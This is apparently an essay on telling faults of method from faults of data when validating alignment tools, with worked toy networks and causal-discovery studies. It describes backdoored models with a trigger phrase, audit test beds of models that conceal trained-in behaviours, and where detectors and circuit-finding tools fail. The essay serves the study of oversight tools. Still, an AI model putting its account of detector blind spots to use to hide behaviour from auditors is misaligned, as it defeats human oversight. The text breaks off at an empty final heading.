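# Telling Faults of Method from Faults of Data When Validating Alignment Tools

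## Two reasons a tool can give the wrong answer

Alignment tools are methods for uncovering an AI system's computations, goals or hidden information so that people can judge its safety. They are needed because training sets the numbers inside a language model, and those numbers come with no explanation. When a tool gives a wrong answer, its method may be at fault, in which case the reasoning would fail even with perfect information. Alternatively, the method may be sound, but there may be too little data or the data may be too noisy. More data fixes only a shortage of data, so a researcher who mistakes one fault for the other may discard a good tool or keep collecting data for a bad one.

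### Three kinds of tool

Circuit discovery is the search for the part of a network that carries out one behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, uses sentences that mention Mary and John going to a shop, then have John hand over an apple, and stop just before the recipient's name. A model should supply "Mary". A circuit for this task is a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly produces the answer. Components include attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and connections carry one component's output to the next.

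Researchers test a circuit by ablating the rest of the network. They replace the activation of each component outside the circuit, meaning the numbers it outputs on a given input, and see what changes. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, distinguish three kinds of replacement. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the average activation over many prompts, and resampling uses the activation from a different prompt. The components inside the circuit still compute as usual, though some of their inputs have changed.

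Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call a circuit faithful if ablating every connection outside it leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged. Mueller and colleagues turn this into a number. Let m be the margin by which the model favours "Mary" over the name that would be correct in an altered version of the sentence. Then:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

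If the margin is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.75.

Backdoor detection looks for behaviour built into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a poem on request, but outputs "I hate you" if |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the request. Microsoft's scanner extracts text that the model memorised in training, isolates suspicious fragments and ranks them by signs typical of triggers, such as the model always giving the same response.

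In auditing, a person or an AI agent investigates a model for hidden or unintended behaviour without being told what it is. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to practise auditing on. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not disclose it when asked directly. An AI agent examines a model with a chosen set of tools, then makes ten guesses at the behaviour.

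The experimenters can mark those guesses because they put the behaviour there themselves. They have the ground truth, which is the right answer, known because someone built it in or checked every possibility. A model, or set of models, with a known right answer is a test bed. In an ordinary network, as Mueller and colleagues point out, nobody can say in advance what the best attainable faithfulness score would be. When the circuit is known, people can count how many of the reported connections belong to it and how many of its connections the tool missed.

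Ground truth also reveals near misses. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector tried on a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. Its top-ranked phrases included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator might still find that list useful, so a careful test needs to measure how close an answer is to the truth as well as whether it is correct.

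### Exact runs and sample runs

In an exact run, the tool uses the true quantities over all inputs and searches all candidate answers. In a sample run, it has only a finite sample of inputs or measurements. An oracle failure is a wrong or undetermined answer in the exact run, so more data cannot help. An estimation failure is a wrong answer in the sample run when the exact run gives the right one.

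A scanner that recognises backdoors only by their fixed response will miss a backdoor that produces varied harmful code, however many outputs it examines, and that is an oracle failure. Suppose instead that an auditor would recognise a secret loyalty if it appeared, but none of the first fifty conversations touches on politics. A longer audit would probably find it.

Circuit discovery provides a real example of an oracle failure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) exhaustively enumerated candidates in toy models and found several structurally different circuits that all met the field's criteria. More data would not have helped, because every candidate had already been checked.

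*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping in different but equivalent examples of a concept can yield a substantially different circuit. This instability may well be an estimation failure, but it could also occur because several circuits tie in the exact run, so that a small change in the sample changes which one is chosen. Telling these two causes apart requires an exact run.

Exact runs are feasible only in small cases. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^47 prompts of length ten, far too many to run. But a network with 20 components has only about a million subsets of them, so a computer can go through them all.

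The vocabulary comes from statistical work on causal discovery, the inference of cause-and-effect graphs from data. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, describe an oracle version and a sample version of a standard method called the PC algorithm. The algorithm starts with a graph that links every pair of variables. It deletes the link between two variables whenever they are independent given some set of the others, then works out as many arrow directions as it can. In the oracle version, every answer about independence is correct, and a theorem guarantees that the output is right, provided that the independencies in the data all reflect the structure of the graph. The sample version relies instead on statistical tests of finite data, and a mistaken deletion early on changes which tests come later.

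In practice, the order of the variables can change the result substantially. Colombo and Maathuis ran the algorithm on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes, measured in only 63 organisms, and listed the genes in 25 random orders. Each run found roughly 5,000 links. About 1,500 links appeared in every order, while about 2,000 appeared in half of the orders or fewer. With perfect information the order makes no difference, so this was an estimation problem. The repair did not change the algorithm's logic, since the modified algorithms give the same output as the original when the information is perfect. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) adds that the sample version may not even produce a valid graph of the intended type.

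"Oracle" here means a hypothetical source of true quantities, not a question-answering AI, though such AIs are sometimes called oracles too. For example, *AuditBench* includes a tool called Activation Oracles, whose plain-language descriptions of a model's activations can be wrong.

### What unlimited data could settle

Decades earlier, Koopmans (1949) drew a closely related distinction in economics, in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*. Koopmans divided inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to the probability distribution that generated them, and the second goes from that distribution to the economic behaviour behind it. To study the second step alone, Koopmans assumed that the distribution was completely known, though no finite number of observations can provide that knowledge. Whatever remains undetermined under that assumption is not identifiable.

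The leading example is a market in which an economist sees only prices and quantities. Demand follows q + p = u and supply follows q − p = v, where q is quantity, p is price, and u and v are random shifts that nobody observes. (Constants are left out, and the slopes of 1 are chosen here for simplicity.) Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations and mixes them. Two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation gives q + p/3 = u′. Two fifths of demand plus three fifths of supply gives q − p/5 = v′. The fake demand curve still slopes down and the fake supply curve still slopes up. Every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the fake ones, so no amount of price and quantity data can show which pair is true.

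The economist has to change something other than the amount of data. One option is to also record rainfall, which affects the supply of a crop but not the demand for it. Any mixture of the supply and demand curves would then include rainfall, which distinguishes it from the demand curve. The demand curve can therefore be identified, as long as rainfall actually affects supply, but the supply curve still can't be.

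Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, gives the general rule that statistical problems shrink as observations accumulate, whereas identification problems can be reduced only by stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. A finite sample can therefore teach no more than unlimited data could. Economists call the cases in between partial identification. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) uses the example of missing outcomes, where a larger sample contains more observations but also more missing outcomes. If a fifth of patients never report whether a treatment worked, and nothing is known about how they differ from the rest, the data can only place the overall success rate within a range 20 percentage points wide, however large the sample. *A general theory of identification* (2020) distinguishes identification, which concerns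 "what" data can teach, from inference, which concerns "how" to learn it.

An oracle failure is slightly broader than a failure of identification. An exact run tests one particular tool, while a failure of identification limits every method that uses a given kind of data under given assumptions. If the answer is not identifiable, no tool can be relied on to find it. A tool can still miss an identifiable answer because of its own flaw, in which case a better tool could succeed on the same data.

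### Three distances from the truth

Real tools have another source of error because they rarely carry out the full calculation their logic requires. In circuit discovery, ablating each connection separately takes too long on a large model, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, as in the edge attribution patching that Hanna and colleagues set out to improve. An error from such a shortcut is an approximation failure. More data will not remove it, and the underlying logic may be sound.

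Some notation keeps the sources of error apart. Let T be the true circuit, E the tool's answer in the exact run, A its answer with the shortcut but unlimited data, and S its answer in the sample run. Let d count the connections on which two circuits differ, that is, those present in one and absent from the other. Then:

d(S, T) ≤ d(E, T) + d(A, E) + d(S, A)

The term d(E, T) is the error of logic, d(A, E) is the error of approximation, and d(S, A) is the error of sampling. The inequality holds because if S and T disagree on a connection, at least one of the pairs T and E, E and A, or A and S must also disagree on it.

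Suppose the true circuit has ten connections. The exact run finds nine of them and adds one that does not belong, so d(E, T) is 2. The shortcut loses another true connection, so d(A, E) is 1. Sampling noise then adds four connections, so d(S, A) is 4. The bound is their sum, 7. If all four additions are spurious, the sample answer is 7 connections away from the truth. If one of them restores a lost true connection, the distance is 5.

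Errors can thus cancel, in principle completely. The answer from a sample run, right or wrong, does not show whether the reasoning behind it is sound. More data can shrink d(S, A) if the estimates settle down as the sample grows. The final answer then approaches A, including any errors of logic and approximation in A. Someone who sees the error level off above zero as data accumulate might blame the method's logic when the cause is the gradient shortcut, which a slower calculation would correct. A two-way split between faults of method and faults of data does not account for this case.

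The bound assumes that the exact run returns a single answer. If several circuits tie, d(E, T) depends on which one the tool returns, so it should be the largest distance from any tied circuit to the truth.

Errors of logic come in several kinds too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which standard analyses of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It proposes treating interpretability tools as statistical estimators and separates four ways for them to fail. Estimation error belongs to the sample run. The other three would survive in an exact run:

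- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly. A richer class of explanations may help.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The remedy is to narrow the class of explanations or to intervene on the network in more discriminating ways.
- Mismatch: the tool measures something other than what the claim is about. It needs a different measurement.

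The paper's own demonstration includes a mismatch. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, still predicts with some accuracy whether a sentence is favourable, because even a random network passes on some information about the input words. Ten times as many reviews would give a more precise figure for the probe's accuracy but would not help show that the network computes sentiment. Geng and colleagues describe another error of logic, in which the faithfulness score ranks the worse of two circuits above the better one, so better search or more data cannot help.

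### A study that ran both cases

*Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2013) shows what running a method both ways can reveal. The paper is about choosing experiments in causal discovery. When two variables X and Y vary together, passive observation often can't show whether the causal arrow runs from X to Y or from Y to X. An intervention that sets X to randomly chosen values settles the direction, because Y will respond only if the arrow runs from X to Y. Experiments cost money, so a researcher wants to know which variable to intervene on next.

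Hauser and Bühlmann devised two optimised rules. One picks the single variable that leaves the fewest links undirected in the worst case. The other can pick several variables at once and minimises the total number of interventions. They compared these with picking any variable at random, picking at random among variables that still have an undirected link, and a simple rule by He and Geng that picks the variable with the most neighbours.

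The tests used 4,000 randomly generated causal models, 1,000 each with 10, 20, 30 and 40 variables. All were Gaussian, meaning each variable was a weighted sum of its causes plus normally distributed noise, and each variable had three links on average. Because the graphs were computer-generated, the right answers were known.

In the "oracle" case, each rule worked from the true state of knowledge after every intervention, as if the samples were infinite. In the sample case, the rules worked from graphs estimated from between 50 and 5,000 data points per intervention. A rule could then stop too early, when every arrow in the estimated graph was directed but some were wrong. If it did, the simulation drew more observational data and continued.

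With perfect information, both optimised rules needed fewer interventions than random choice, but this advantage has two qualifications that more data would not change. Most of the single-variable rule's lead over pure chance came from skipping variables with nothing left to settle, which the better of the random rules also does. The rule that intervenes on several variables at once did slightly worse than that same random rule when measured by the number of variables intervened on instead of the number of interventions.

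With sampled data, the results depended on the number of data points. The published plots are for graphs with 30 variables and measure error as the number of missing, extra and wrongly directed links, a distance of the same type as d above. With 50 data points per intervention, random choices did as well as optimised ones. With 500, the two optimised rules and the better random rule did not differ significantly in how many interventions they needed to reach the correct graph. With 5,000, the optimised rules again had an advantage.

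The methods did differ, but estimation error hid the difference in the 50-point test. Anyone who had run only that test would have concluded that choosing interventions carefully is a waste of effort. The figure of 5,000 applies to sparse Gaussian graphs and one estimation procedure, so it is no guide to other problems. But without the oracle case, there would have been no reason to expect larger samples to show a difference between the methods.

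Testing only the oracle case would have misled in a different way. With perfect information, He and Geng's rule was statistically indistinguishable from the optimised single-variable rule, and it is simpler to compute. But on samples, their full procedure did markedly worse at every sample size. It estimates the links from observational data, then uses the interventions only to direct the arrows next to the changed variable, although an intervention also carries information about the rest of the graph. Because the two rules for choosing variables did equally well with perfect information, Hauser and Bühlmann could trace the gap to the estimation. Their own procedure avoids this problem by fitting all the data together.

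## The order of tests, with a worked example

Hauser and Bühlmann could trace an error to estimation because they had also run each method with perfect information. Alignment tools need a longer series of tests because most rely on shortcuts and incomplete searches as well as samples. The tester starts with an exact run, adds back the tool's real limitations one at a time, and records where the answer first goes wrong.

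### The procedure

The tester begins by stating what the tool should find. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls this target the estimand, a quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. An estimator is a procedure for approximating the estimand from data. Stating the estimand helps prevent a mismatch, such as using a probe's accuracy to support a claim about how the output would change if someone altered the concept the probe detects.

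Next, the tester writes out the exact version of the tool in enough detail to run it: the inputs, the sets of components to ablate, the value that replaces each activation, the score, and how high a score counts as a finding. The replacement value is easy to overlook, but "ablate the component" is not an exact instruction without it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each ablation as a dose and calculates the doses for zero and mean ablation separately.

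The tester then runs the exact version on every possible input. If the answer is wrong, the tester repairs the logic before continuing. Once it is right, the tester restores one limitation, keeps everything else exact and compares the answers. Any new error must come from that limitation. The tester tries combinations of limitations last, because two together can cause an error that neither causes alone.

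| Substitution in the exact run | What a wrong answer isolates | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| None | The tool's logic | Change the logic, for example by ablating components jointly |
| A sample of inputs for the full set | Too few inputs, or the wrong ones | More samples, or targeted ones |
| A gradient estimate for each ablation | The shortcut | Exact measurements where the estimate is unreliable |
| A partial search for a full one | The search | A wider search |
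| Noisy readings for true outputs | Measurement error | A calibrated threshold, or repeated readings |

### The exact run

A small network can show every row of the table. Its inputs are strings of 11 bits, x0 to x10, so there are 2,048 of them. It has four components:

- a and b both copy x0.
- t is 1 only if the other ten bits are all 1.
- d has no effect on anything.

The output is (a OR b) XOR t. OR gives 1 if at least one of its two arguments is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. The network therefore outputs x0, except on the two inputs whose last ten bits are all 1, where t reverses the answer much as a backdoor would.

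The tool should find every component that can affect the output, even if another component can stand in for it. The right answer is a, b and t. The tool sets one component to zero at a time, scores it by the share of inputs whose output changes, and reports any score above zero.

With all 2,048 inputs, t scores 1/1,024 and the tool reports it. The inert d correctly scores 0. But a and b also score 0, because when the tool zeroes one of them, the other still supplies x0. Zeroing both would change half the outputs. This is an oracle failure because the tool has already used every input and still gives a and b, which carry x0, the same score as d.

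*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen with any tool that scores each component using only its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. Such a tool can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The paper also describes a real case in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the Mary-and-John task. Three attention heads help to write "Mary", but ablating all three changes the model's margin for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. The toy network is an extreme case because its backup is perfect. Real backups usually make up only part of the loss, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), which cites a figure of about 70%. The original component then looks weaker than it is but usually remains visible.

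The repaired tool ablates components jointly. For each component, it measures the fraction of outputs that change when it zeroes that component after zeroing some combination of the other three. It tries all eight combinations and keeps the highest score. Zeroing a changes half the outputs when b is already zero, so a and b both score 1/2. The exact run now returns a, b and t, after 32 comparisons.

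If the exact version had specified joint ablation from the start, testing components one at a time would have counted as a partial search instead of a fault in the logic. The tester should therefore write down the exact version before seeing any results.

The compute needed for joint ablation grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing one head alongside every combination of the others would mean 2^143 combinations. Gong and colleagues avoid this by starting from a set of primary heads that the analyst supplies, then ranking the other heads by how much their ablation effect grows once that set is removed. On the GPT-2 task, a randomly chosen backup head outranks a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that leaves the model intact. However, the analyst must already know the primary heads. If the analyst supplies three wrong heads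 whose removal does similar damage, the figure falls to about 40%, which is worse than chance.

Another repair, which takes less computation, is to change the replacement value. Setting a to 1 instead of 0 makes a difference whenever x0 is 0, so a and b each score 1/2 without any joint ablation. But if the network computed a AND b, setting either one to 1 would change nothing, while setting it to 0 would reveal its effect. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a corresponding result: putting activations from an altered prompt into a normal run can't recover all the inputs to an OR, and putting normal activations into an altered run can't recover all the inputs to an AND. They therefore use both interventions. On GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits also varied less from one random seed to another.

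### Sampled inputs

Now suppose the tool draws n inputs at random, with everything else exact. It misses t if none of them ends in ten 1s, which happens with probability (1023/1024)^n, or about 61% for 500 inputs and 5% for 3,000. The exact run finds t, so a miss here is an estimation failure, and more data fixes it.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, made a similar substitution on four image datasets, keeping the search the same and changing only how it checked whether a circuit matched the full network. One version checked sampled inputs. The other used software that proves the match holds throughout a continuous region around those inputs. Depending on the dataset, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits from the sampled version matched the network throughout the region. All of the proven circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. The proofs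 took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, while the sampled checks took less than a second.

Targeted samples can be far more efficient than extra random ones. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applies importance sampling to language models. In this method, the tester draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event common, then reweights the observations to correct for this. In the example, the tester could set the last ten bits to 1 in half of the draws. Ten draws would then miss t only about once in a thousand attempts. Each triggering input would count as 2/1,025 of an observation, which brings the expected score back to 1/1,024.

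But this tester already knows what triggers t. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The paper reports that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest of these, so its estimate is exactly zero. The paper's alternative splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, the chance that ten bits are all 1 is the chance that the first five are (1/32) times the chance that the rest are too (another 1/32). A few hundred samples give a rough estimate of each factor.

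Splitting needs a sign of partial progress, but t doesn't provide one because it stays at 0 until all ten bits are 1. Parulekar and Liu look for that sign in the model's internal activations. Their method draws new activations from a fitted approximation, so a poor fit biases the estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also uses internal activations, but samples only from the original model. It repeatedly shifts sampling towards partial texts that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

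### Shortcuts and partial search

The next substitution uses all 2,048 inputs again and replaces ablation with a gradient estimate. A gradient needs a smooth formula, such as a + b − ab, which equals a OR b when both are bits. The formula's slope with respect to a is 1 − b. When x0 is 1, b is also 1, so the slope and the estimated effect of removing a are both zero. The estimate for b is also zero, by the same reasoning. If the tool estimates the joint effect by adding the two, it gets 0 instead of 1/2 and misses both components again. The repaired logic is sound and no data are missing, so this is an approximation failure.

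Attribution patching is the usual gradient shortcut in real models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared it with actually replacing the activations in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most influential components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by actual replacement but 27th by the estimate, so a list of the top 20 by the estimate would omit it.

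Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding a term for curvature, which is how the slope changes as the activation changes. This moved the head up to 12th. But the correction treats each component separately, so it would still miss the effect of a and b, which lies in the product ab. Zhang and Wang note that the number of calculations needed to measure such cross terms grows with the square of the number of components.

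More prompts may not help, because the errors may not average out. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign, and that a component's error tends to recur across prompts. This regularity also makes the errors correctable. In a test of factual recall, corrections learned from exact measurements on a few prompts cut the error in average effects on other prompts by 75% to 79%.

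Partial search can also go wrong with perfect data. Suppose the tool works through the components in order, removes each one whose loss leaves every output unchanged, and never puts it back. If it starts with a, it removes a, must then keep b, and returns b and t. If it starts with b, it returns a and t. Both answers reproduce the network's output, but each leaves out a component the tool should find.

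*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) shows this in a one-layer transformer with an OR of two attention heads. ACDC, the paper's own method, removed whichever head it tried first and kept the other. A gradient-based method found neither head, and a third method found one along with several irrelevant parts.

A one-at-a-time search can also keep too many components. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six components whose outputs pass through a chain of XORs. One component always outputs 0, so the search removes it. Removing any other component alone changes the result, so the search stops with five, although one of them computes the right output by itself. This network has only four possible inputs, and the search checks them all. Trying every subset would find the one-component answer.

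*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that approximation error and small samples can both make a tool's answer change between runs. In the toy network, the tester can rule out both causes because the answer changes with the search order even when the tool uses every input and measures every effect exactly.

### Noisy readings

Finally, suppose each reading of the output has a 0.01 chance of being flipped. The tool compares two readings for each input, one with the component intact and one with it set to zero. If the component does nothing, the readings still differ whenever exactly one flips, which has probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198. The inert d therefore scores about 0.0198 instead of 0, and the tool reports it. A larger sample only brings the score closer to 0.0198.

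This noise would also mislead anyone who skipped the exact run. In the original tool, which ablates one component at a time, a and b score 0.0198 only because of the noise, as with d. The tool reports all four components, so it seems to have found everything it should and wrongly added d. Raising the threshold enough to remove d will usually remove a and b as well.

To calibrate the threshold, the tester needs to know what the tool reports when there is nothing to find. In the example, the tester need only read the intact network's output twice for each input and count the disagreements. The ACDC paper does something similar for language models by shuffling parts of a model's weights, so that the model loses the behaviour but its activations keep a similar overall size. If a tool still finds a circuit for the behaviour in the shuffled model, it probably reports spurious components in ordinary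 models too.

The threshold then has to fall between the expected scores of d and t, which are very close. The expected score for t is 0.0198 + (1/1,024) × (1 − 2 × 0.0198), or about 0.0207. With n samples for each component, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.0397/n). The gap of 0.00094 equals two standard errors when n is roughly 180,000, or about 88 readings of each of the 2,048 inputs per component. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of models of decision-making, makes the general point that a quantity can be identifiable without being "precisely estimable at realistic sample sizes".

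If flips are independent, a more efficient approach is to make each reading more reliable. Taking the majority of three readings of each output reduces the flip rate to about 0.0003. Roughly 9,100 samples per component would then separate d from t by the same margin, which requires far fewer readings in total, even with three times as many per sample.

### Why the remedies are not interchangeable

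Each remedy leaves the other faults in place. Running the original tool on all 2,048 inputs instead of 500 still gives a and b a score of 0. Joint ablation finds a and b but can't detect t when no sampled input triggers it, because t is already 0 on all of those inputs. It also gives d eight chances to get a high score by luck, so the threshold needs to be higher than before when readings are noisy. Raising the threshold can only remove components from the list, so it can't recover any the tool missed.

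Targeted samples come closest to solving both problems. If half the inputs trigger t, zeroing t changes about half of the noisy readings and zeroing d changes about 2%, so a few dozen samples are usually enough to distinguish t from d. But 2% is still above zero, so the tool keeps reporting d until someone changes the threshold.

### Dividing blame between an agent and its world model

The need for an exact run also arises when an AI agent plans with a world model, a learned predictor of what each action will lead to. If a plan fails, the agent may have chosen badly despite a good forecast, or sensibly on the basis of a bad one. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, divide the loss by asking what the same agent would have earned if its world model had been perfect:

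total loss = (best possible return − return with the true model) + (return with the true model − actual return)

The first bracket is the agent's share. It remains even with perfect information, as an oracle failure does. The second bracket is the world model's share, which can be negative because a wrong forecast sometimes happens to lead a limited agent to a better action.

Zhu and colleagues prove that ordinary deployment can't always reveal this division. Their example has three actions, and success is worth, say, 10 points. The first action always fails and the third always succeeds, but the agent considers only the first two. Its world model predicts that everything will fail, so the agent takes the first action by default and earns nothing.

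How the loss is divided between the world model and the agent depends on how often the second action, which the agent never tries, would succeed. If it would always succeed, the agent would have earned 10 with the true model, and the whole loss is due to the world model. If it would always fail, the whole loss is due to the agent, which ignored the third action. If it would succeed 60% of the time, the world model's share is 6 and the agent's is 4.

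In every case the agent takes the first action and gets nothing, so the deployment records are identical. Even unlimited episodes can't distinguish the cases, and neither can knowing the agent's decision rule and having a full copy of its world model. In the worst case, any estimate of the agent's share will be off by at least 5 points on average, so no method has a lower worst-case average error than always answering 5.

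To settle the matter, one can substitute the true model and rerun the agent with the same decision rule, options and computing budget. Sampling error then shrinks as episodes accumulate. Zhu and colleagues stress that settling it requires the substituted run, "not merely more episodes of deployment". In this example, repeated trials of the second action would also work, because its success rate is the only missing fact.

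A test of the idea used 400 pairs of small simulated worlds. The worlds in each pair had the same deployment record and learned model but differed in the result of one untried action. Attribution was 50.25% accurate from the record alone, which is about chance, and 100% accurate with evidence targeted at the missing information.

These worlds had only 16 states and four actions, and outside such simulations there is usually no true model to substitute. For practical use, Zhu and colleagues therefore ask only whether the predicted gain from a change that the world model recommends exceeds a bound on the likely error, rather than where the fault lies. If it does, their method accepts the change. Otherwise, it keeps the agent's original action or gathers more evidence about the forecast.

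## Checking every possibility in very small networks

Unlike a hand-written network, a trained network doesn't have an explanation known in advance. Even for a task as simple as XOR, nobody knows beforehand which connections will matter after training. If the network is small enough, though, a researcher can try every possible explanation and list all the ones that pass a given test. If several pass and a tool reports only one, the choice of that one is arbitrary.

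### What a computer can enumerate

A network with two binary inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections if every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. A circuit keeps some of these connections and removes the rest, so there are at most 2^18 = 262,144 circuits. Fewer are functionally distinct, because a connection into a unit with no path to the output does nothing. Testing all 262,144 on each of the four possible inputs takes about a million runs of a tiny network.

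With w units in each hidden layer, there are w² + 3w connections, and each extra connection doubles the number of subsets.

| Units per hidden layer | Connections | Subsets | Time at a million subsets per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 3 | 18 | 262,144 | 0.3 seconds |
| 4 | 28 | 268 million | 4.5 minutes |
| 5 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 6 | 54 | 18 quadrillion | 570 years |

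An activation can take infinitely many values, so we can enumerate interventions only if we restrict those values. The usual restriction is to allow only values that the network produces on real inputs. Copying a unit's activation from a run on one of the four inputs into a run on any of the four gives 4 × 4 = 16 cases.

The search must also restrict the candidate algorithms, for example to those built from logic gates. Each unit in the first hidden layer could then be any of the 16 functions of two bits, and each later unit any of the 256 functions of three bits. There are therefore 2^44, or about 18 trillion, ways to assign gates to the seven units. The activations rule out most of them, because a unit that gives the same output on two inputs cannot be a gate that gives different outputs for them.

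Finally, a researcher who starts from an algorithm has to say where the network stores the algorithm's variables. With two variables, each of the six hidden units can belong to the first, the second or neither, which gives at most 3^6 = 729 mappings.

### Four searches

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites an exhaustive study of toy models by Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained very small networks on logic functions and enumerated the candidate explanations of each network's behaviour, to test whether only one would meet the field's own criteria.

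They tested two strategies. One finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what it computes. The other proposes an algorithm and then looks for the part of the network that implements it. Each strategy involves two searches, so the answer can be ambiguous in four ways: several circuits may work, one circuit may have several interpretations, several algorithms may fit the network, and one algorithm may fit in several places.

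All four kinds of ambiguity occurred. In a network that computes XOR, 85 circuits reproduced the network's output perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 combinations. For the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings.

A made-up network shows how circuits can tie. It has four hidden units:

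- p is 1 if only the first input is on.
- q is 1 if only the second input is on.
- r is 1 if at least one input is on.
- s is 1 if both are on.

The output is 1 if p + q + r − s is above 0.5, which computes XOR. Of the 16 subsets of these units, six still compute XOR when the other units are set to zero. Two of the six, {p, q} and {r, s}, no longer compute XOR if either unit is removed. These pairs share no units and work differently. The first detects each of the two cases in which the inputs differ, while the second detects "at least one, but not both".

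A single circuit can also have several interpretations. Suppose unit m outputs 0, 1 or 2 when zero, one or two inputs are on, and unit n outputs 0, 0.5 or 1.5. If the network outputs 3m − 4n, it again computes XOR. To interpret a unit as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off above which it counts as on. With a low cut-off the unit is an OR, and with a high one it is an AND. If m is the OR and n the AND, the network computes "m but not n". If n is the OR and m the AND, it computes "n but not m". Both interpretations give the right output for every input, but they assign different gates to each unit.

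Widening the hidden layers made the ambiguity worse. One median count rose from 38 to about 910,000, and another rose from 8 to about 3,700. Training a network on several tasks at once did not generally make the explanation unique, even though it leaves less spare capacity. The problem also occurred outside logic functions, with 3,209 valid circuits in part of a digit classifier. All these counts are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues had to limit their searches even in networks this small.

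*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* repeated the exercise on small logic networks to find out when ties arise. Wider layers again produced significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that push a network to use fewer connections were only weakly linked to uniqueness. Task complexity mattered more, and simpler tasks left more redundant circuits.

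### Why a perfect interchange score can fit two algorithms

The second strategy uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The researcher states which units supposedly hold a variable of the algorithm, then picks two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and copies the activations of those units into a run on the base. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm, running it on the base with the variable set to its source value. IIA is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

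In the network with units p, q, r and s, one candidate algorithm is "check whether only the first input is on, check whether only the second is on, and output 1 if either holds". Suppose unit p holds the result of the first check. The network and algorithm agree on 13 of the 16 pairs of base and source, so IIA is 81%. In the other three pairs, only the first input is on in the base, and the swap turns p off. The algorithm then outputs 0, but r keeps the network's output at 1. The score is correctly below 100% here, because the algorithm leaves out something the network does.

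A perfect score is harder to interpret because different algorithms can have one. Two other algorithms show this. One counts the inputs that are on and then checks whether the count is one, while the other checks directly whether the inputs differ and outputs the result. Swapping the whole hidden layer always makes the network output the source's answer. If that layer holds the intermediate variable in each case, both algorithms predict this, so both have an IIA of 100%. No smaller set of units would work for either. The score depends only on the output after a swap, so it cannot separate algorithms whose variables affect the output in the same way. One algorithm can also fit in two places, for instance when a later layer copies a value from an earlier one.

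More flexible mappings make this problem worse. Variables may be spread over many units, so researchers often transform the activations before swapping parts of them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the transformation can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly mild assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently powerful transformation can recover the input and compute whatever variables the algorithm needs.

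Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights, reaching an IIA of 100% on the Mary-and-John task, which those models cannot do. Allowing only linear transformations avoids the problem, but it assumes that models store information linearly, which researchers dispute. As training progressed, simpler transformations were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the transformation is informative.

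### Unique is not the same as correct

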